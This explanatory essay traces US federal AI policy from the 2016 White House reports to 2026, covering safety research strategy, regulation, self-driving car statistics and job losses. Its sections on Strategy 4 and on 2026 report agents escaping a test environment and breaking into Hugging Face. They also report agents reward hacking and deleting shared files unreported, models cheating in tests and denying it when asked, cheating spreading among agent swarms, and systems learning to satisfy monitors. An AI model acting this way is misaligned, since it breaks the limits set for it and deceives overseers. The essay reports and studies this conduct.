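A different group wrote the National Science and Technology Council's R&D plan. Lynne Parker, a division director at the National Science Foundation, co-chaired its task force with Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. Two officials who coordinated federal computing research signed the plan's cover letter.

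The fourth of the plan's seven strategies is to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. The task force gave four reasons why this is difficult:

- The surroundings of an AI system can have too many possible states to test, so it may meet conditions that its designers never considered.
- A system that keeps learning after its release may start to behave unpredictably.
- People's goals are hard to translate into instructions, so the programmed goal may differ from the intended one.
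- Safety can depend on how users respond to a system, and users vary.

The first three overlap with the problems of the cleaning robot, and the task force cited that paper.

Most of Strategy 4 is about research on present systems. The task force wanted AI that could explain its results because a doctor, for example, needs to know the reasons for a diagnosis. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of explicit questions, were already explainable but generally less accurate than opaque methods. A trustworthy system should also be open to audit and let its user take back control. The task force was concerned about attackers who contaminate training data or alter an object slightly so that software no longer recognises it.

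For verification and validation, the task force suggested that systems running alone for long periods might have to detect, diagnose and repair their own faults. Its example was NASA software that looks for unusual readings from equipment, including the space shuttle's. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing a version in a transport plane and almost immediately saved ten times as much in maintenance. Monitoring an AI system is harder than using AI to monitor a machine, because the system may learn to satisfy the monitor.

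The strategy ends with a passage headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". In it, the task force said that AI systems "may eventually become capable" of recursive self-improvement, which it defined as software making substantial changes to itself without human programmers. To keep such systems safe, it called for research on four things:

1. Architectures that monitor whether a system's behaviour is still consistent with its designers' original goals.
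2. Ways to confine a system while people evaluate it.
3. Value learning, in which a system infers what its users want.
4. Value frameworks that provably resist a system's changes to itself.

Confinement is now a practical need. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

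The fourth item could conflict with the rest of the strategy. If the designers got the goal wrong, which the task force said was hard to avoid, they will want to change it. A system that protects its values when it edits itself might also prevent its designers from changing them. Nick Bostrom's reply to OSTP had raised the related problem of systems that resist interruption.

The October report has a different emphasis, since the committee set such risks aside as "speculative". The two documents are compatible, because both recommended some long-term research, and software that rewrites itself would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. But the October report doesn't mention that the government's research planners already wanted work on confining such software.

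Matheny may be one reason the passage is there. In 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. In Pittsburgh he named verification, validation, security and control as the requirements for AI, and Strategy 4 covers all of them. This is only a guess, because the plan does not credit particular passages to anyone.

### Money and later versions of the plan

The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The task force wrote that safety and security needed "additional investments", but Strategy 4 does not set an amount or reserve any part of that budget for them. The covering letter left agencies to pursue their own priorities within their own budgets. The plan's two formal recommendations were for a framework to coordinate research and a study of the workforce.

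Agencies could still choose to fund safety research. In Pittsburgh, Matheny invited proposals, including for small studies that might take his agency "from disbelief to doubt". The attendee who took notes thought that practical projects with some long-term value could win government money, even from sceptical officials. IARPA later started TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors that attackers have hidden in trained models. TrojAI fits the strategy's section on security much better than its closing passage.

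The Trump administration's 2019 update kept all seven strategies, including Strategy 4's passage on self-improvement, and added an eighth on partnerships with industry. The Biden administration's 2023 update added a ninth, on international collaboration, and rewrote Strategy 4. The new version replaced the separate section on long-term safety and value alignment with a brief mention of existential risk from general AI, which the 2016 version had not mentioned.

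In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked for public comments on a new plan. Its AI Action Plan that July said the new plan should prioritize interpretability, control and robustness, but did not list value alignment. Interpretability is close to what the 2016 task force called explainability, and robustness was part of its section on security.

### Reward hacking in 2026

Companies and governments now measure reward hacking. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December 2026. It reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from those two companies. The table adds rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

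| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 percent |

The lowest rates show that developers can make this kind of cheating rare. But even at 0.8 percent, agents cheat in eight of every thousand runs, and companies use them for far more than a thousand tasks.

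Gray Swan also uses the term more broadly than Amodei and his colleagues did in 2016. It includes both tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. This is closer to the broken vase example in the 2016 list than to the switched-off camera.

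Government testers have found the same behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. All five frontier models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, and most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute had not prompted any of them to cheat. It used another AI model to search the records for cheating, which could miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. NIST, the US federal standards agency, also found confirmed cases in records of earlier tests.

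In 2016 the example was one robot working alone. Agents now often work in groups, and they can learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 percent among those that had not.

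This is a problem for Moore's approach, because a developer who tests one agent at a time may find a low rate of cheating that rises once agents can see each other's work.

### Justified confidence in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles the safety cases that the 2016 committee wanted AI developers to learn to make. One part deals with misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that depart from what the developers intended. In it, the company argues claim by claim that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the worst outcomes. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

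METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

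The models might still meet the 2016 standard as the committee worded it, because a system too weak to cause a catastrophe does not pose an unacceptable risk of one. But that reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says the company made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. METR had much more access, including to a large amount of unpublished data, for a second review in November, which covered the risks of AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed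 the company's early-warning threshold.

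## What did the reports recommend on regulation and jobs?

In the October report, the National Science and Technology Council's committee wanted the agencies that already oversaw cars, aircraft and other products to oversee the AI inside them too. It did not propose a general AI law or a new regulator. It left most of the discussion of jobs to the December report, in which White House economists expected low-paid workers to suffer most.

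### The regulatory method

The committee's method is for products that contain AI and could harm the public. It has three steps:

1. Weigh the risks that AI would reduce against the risks it would add.
2. If existing rules cover the risk, ask whether they are already adequate or need adapting.
3. If a new requirement would raise costs or slow down useful inventions, look for ways to lower those costs without making people less safe or the market less fair.

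The first step means an agency should not reject a driverless car just because it will sometimes kill someone. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, so imperfect driverless cars could still save many lives.

The second step assumes that some agency is already responsible. The committee did not explain what to do about a risk that no agency covers. This gap was small when AI was built into cars and drones, but it is large for a model that can write software, give medical advice and draft contracts.

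As support, the committee cited the replies to OSTP's consultation, which came from a small, self-selected group. It reported a general consensus among respondents that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time" and that the goals and structure of existing rules were good enough.

An agency needs to understand a product to regulate it well. Recommendation 5 was to give technical experts a place in senior discussions about regulation. Recommendation 6 was to find such people through staff exchanges and special hiring powers. One existing programme lets universities and state governments temporarily lend employees to federal agencies.

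The Federal Aviation Administration's rule on small drones, which took effect in August 2016, shows how the committee expected rules to change. It allowed widespread commercial flights for the first time, but only by day, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as it learned how to do so safely. Recommendation 9 was to keep developing rules this way for drones and automated cars. Recommendation 8 was to invest in automated air traffic control, because a system that relied on people talking to each other probably couldn't handle the expected traffic.

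### How many miles would show that a self-driving car is safe?

Self-driving cars were the committee's main example. About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, a rate the committee thought would be very hard for a machine to match.

It is also hard to show that a machine has matched it. The calculation for rare software faults applies here too, with miles in place of tests. Cars no safer than human drivers would cover *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − 1/100,000,000)ⁿ, which has to fall to 5 percent for 95 percent confidence:

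*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00000001) ≈ 300 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used the same formula but got 275 million miles because they started from a slightly higher death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to go that far. By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves without a death. Human drivers would also cover that distance without a death about 99 percent of the time, so the record was almost no evidence of whether Google's cars were less deadly.

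Even 300 million miles is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes no deaths during testing. A car as safe as a human driver would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without a death, and a car twice as safe would have about a 22 percent chance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

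Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. They recommended other ways of testing, and regulations designed from the start to change with the technology. This is good support for Recommendation 9, since requiring proof of safety in advance would in practice ban the cars, and requiring no evidence at all would mean testing them on the public.

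Less serious accidents are much more common, so they provide evidence sooner. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough for the same confidence. But the car industry, unlike commercial airlines, had no industry-wide way to share incident reports, and states and cities recorded non-fatal crashes in different ways, if at all. The committee pointed out that without consistent reports of incidents and near misses, developers would have to test their cars over more miles to show that they were safe.

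Shared data would also help the cars drive better. Software that learns from examples is more reliable when it has been trained on similar cases, and one company's cars may never encounter a particular rare hazard. Following traffic law is not enough to handle some of these cases, since a skilled driver may cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. In Recommendation 7, the committee said the Department of Transportation should work with companies and researchers to share more data while protecting privacy. It did not propose requiring them to share it, although a company might well prefer to keep its failures from its competitors.

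Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now publishes its own crash figures. For every million miles driven, its cars have been in 0.28 crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, compared with 1.63 for human drivers in its benchmark, or 83 percent fewer. The company's comparison does not establish how often its cars kill people, but it shows how much sooner a developer can learn from more common accidents than from fatal ones.

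### Decisions about people, and weapons

The committee was also concerned about software that helps decide who gets bail, parole or a job. It gave an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to show that such software can be biased even when its developer is not.

Suppose a website trains a model to spot false names, and the model learns that a first name nobody else has is probably invented. This rule may be useful overall, but it will reject a larger share of real names from an ethnic minority with different names, simply because the minority is smaller. A first name that one in a thousand people have within their own ethnic group should turn up nine or ten times among 9,500 people from the majority, but usually once or not at all among 500 people from the minority.

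Recommendation 16 said that federal agencies should take extra care to ensure that systems like these are effective and fair. Recommendation 17 covered state and local governments, which run most courts and police forces. It said that federal agencies that pay for such software through grants should review the grant terms to ensure that the products are backed by evidence that they are effective and fair, and that their results are sufficiently transparent. This recommendation had more potential force than most of the others, because a city that wants a grant has a reason to accept its conditions.

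Recommendation 23 was that the government finish a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, consistent with international humanitarian law. A 2012 Defense Department directive already required senior officials to review any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force by itself, both before formal development and again before use. The directive neither banned nor encouraged such weapons.

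### Did the committee leave too much to industry?

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared the October report with reports from committees of the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. They thought the American committee relied too heavily on companies, both to develop AI and to define what good AI would be. They likened adapting existing rules to trying to fit "new round pegs into old square holes". They wanted a bolder strategy with a clearer role for government, and thought a new federal body to advise on robotics and AI was worth considering.

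Cath and colleagues also found some of the recommendations vague. The committee wanted AI systems to be more transparent, but did not recommend specific methods. It wanted unbiased data, but did not say who would decide whether a data set was biased. Cath and colleagues warned that teaching engineers ethics, though important, could become a way for governments to pass responsibility to companies and citizens. They thought a weapons policy consistent with humanitarian law did not go far enough, because it left open what values should guide the use of AI in war.

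Their objection to existing rules is weaker for cars than for most other uses of AI, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can recall unsafe vehicles whether a person or a computer is driving.

The European Parliament committee's draft, which Cath and colleagues preferred in some respects, also gives some support to the case for restraint. It proposed a European agency for robotics and AI, a register of all smart robots and possibly compulsory insurance. But it was mainly about robots and, as they noted, did not explicitly include AI without a body. A detailed law based on it would have covered delivery robots and probably missed large language models. The agency would have stayed useful for longer than the register, because its staff could have turned to language models when these became important.

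### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than the committee had. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests.

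Recommendation 12 of the 2016 report was for companies to keep the government informed voluntarily. Biden's staff may have come up with their similar idea without drawing on the report, since anyone worried about powerful models would want to know who was building them.

The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, his administration told agencies to look for federal rules that held AI back and to revise or repeal them. It also wanted agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding money for AI, and to limit the funding if those laws might make it less effective. The 2016 committee had wanted to use grants for nearly the opposite purpose, to make states and cities more careful about the AI they bought. The 2025 plan kept some oversight, including federal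 tests of the most capable models for risks to national security.

In late September 2026, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House, where several signed a voluntary safety accord. Stan (*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk as signatories, and reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The one-page document contains no penalties or timetable. The accord is much closer to the self-regulation that Cath and her colleagues had warned about than anything in the October 2016 report.

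On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general.) It will coordinate federal work on AI, consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel director. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

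The task force has more senior members than the 2016 subcommittee, but Stan reports that it has no budget and no legal authority. It cannot block a dangerous training run, and the following month Amodei asked Congress to create a power to do so. The president's science adviser, who holds Holdren's old post, is not one of its four leaders.

The FTC does have legal powers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. The 2016 committee had similarly recommended that existing agencies apply their general powers to AI. But the FTC usually protects consumers and competition, so this case will test how far its powers extend.

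### What the December report said about jobs

Five White House offices wrote the December report, and Holdren signed its cover letter along with Megan Smith and three other senior officials. The letter repeats the October forecast about General AI, but changes the likelihood of machines reaching human-level general intelligence within twenty years from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" without explanation.

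The White House economists began with two estimates of the share of American jobs at risk from automation over the next decade or two. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had asked AI experts which occupations machines could take over, and estimated 47 percent. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated 9 percent, reasoning that machines take over individual tasks and that most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate.

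The economists then used Frey and Osborne's results to compare jobs by pay:

| Hourly pay | Jobs under pressure from automation |
|---|---|
| Less than $20 | 83 percent |
| $20 to $40 | 31 percent |
| More than $40 | 4 percent |

The text describes these figures as shares of jobs, but the axis of the accompanying chart is labelled "median probability of automation". If the label is right, 83 percent is the risk for a typical low-paid occupation, and the share of low-paid jobs at risk could be quite different. Either way, the economists expected low-paid workers to be hit hardest. The OECD figures show a similar pattern by education, with 44 percent of workers who had not finished high school holding highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

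The economists made their own estimate for automated vehicles. For each driving occupation, they judged what share of jobs the technology might replace or substantially change, based on how much of the work was not driving. School bus drivers also look after children, for instance, so most of their jobs seemed safe.

| Occupation | Jobs in May 2015 | Share threatened | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
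| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,000 | 80–100 percent | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827,000 | 20–60 percent | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special bus drivers | 506,000 | 30–40 percent | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed drivers | 364,000 | 90–100 percent | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181,000 | 60–100 percent | 109,000–181,000 |
| City and long-distance bus drivers | 169,000 | 60–100 percent | 101,000–169,000 |

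"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing US jobs, more than half of them driving heavy trucks. The estimate excludes any new jobs that the technology might create, and the White House economists warned that the changes could take years or decades.

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* proposed three strategies. The first was to invest in AI, including research and a more diverse workforce. The second was to educate and train people for future jobs, from early schooling to retraining for adults. The third was to help workers who lost their jobs and ensure that pay rose with productivity, through stronger unemployment insurance, more bargaining power for workers, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

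There was a strong case for giving displaced workers more help. American workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were still earning at least 10 percent less a decade later. The government spent 0.1 percent of national income on retraining and job-search programmes, compared with an average of 0.6 percent in other OECD countries. Cath and colleagues thought the economists should have tailored their proposals more closely to AI, since many would have been worthwhile without it. But that also makes those policies useful even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

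### The risk to skilled workers

The White House economists recognised that skilled office work might be more exposed than their table of pay suggested. They wrote that AI could not yet match people's creativity, judgement or social intelligence, but that it was improving at translation and basic writing. They added that high salaries give companies a reason to automate skilled work. Tax software had already let less qualified staff replace some accountants. In a passage they called speculative, they considered whether AI might replace so much human work that society would need a way other than wages to share what it produced.

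If AI led employers to create fewer office jobs, the economists' remedies would not fit the problem very well. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance help people who have lost a job but do little for a graduate who never got one. Sending more people to college, a large part of the second strategy, could even increase the number of people looking for office work.
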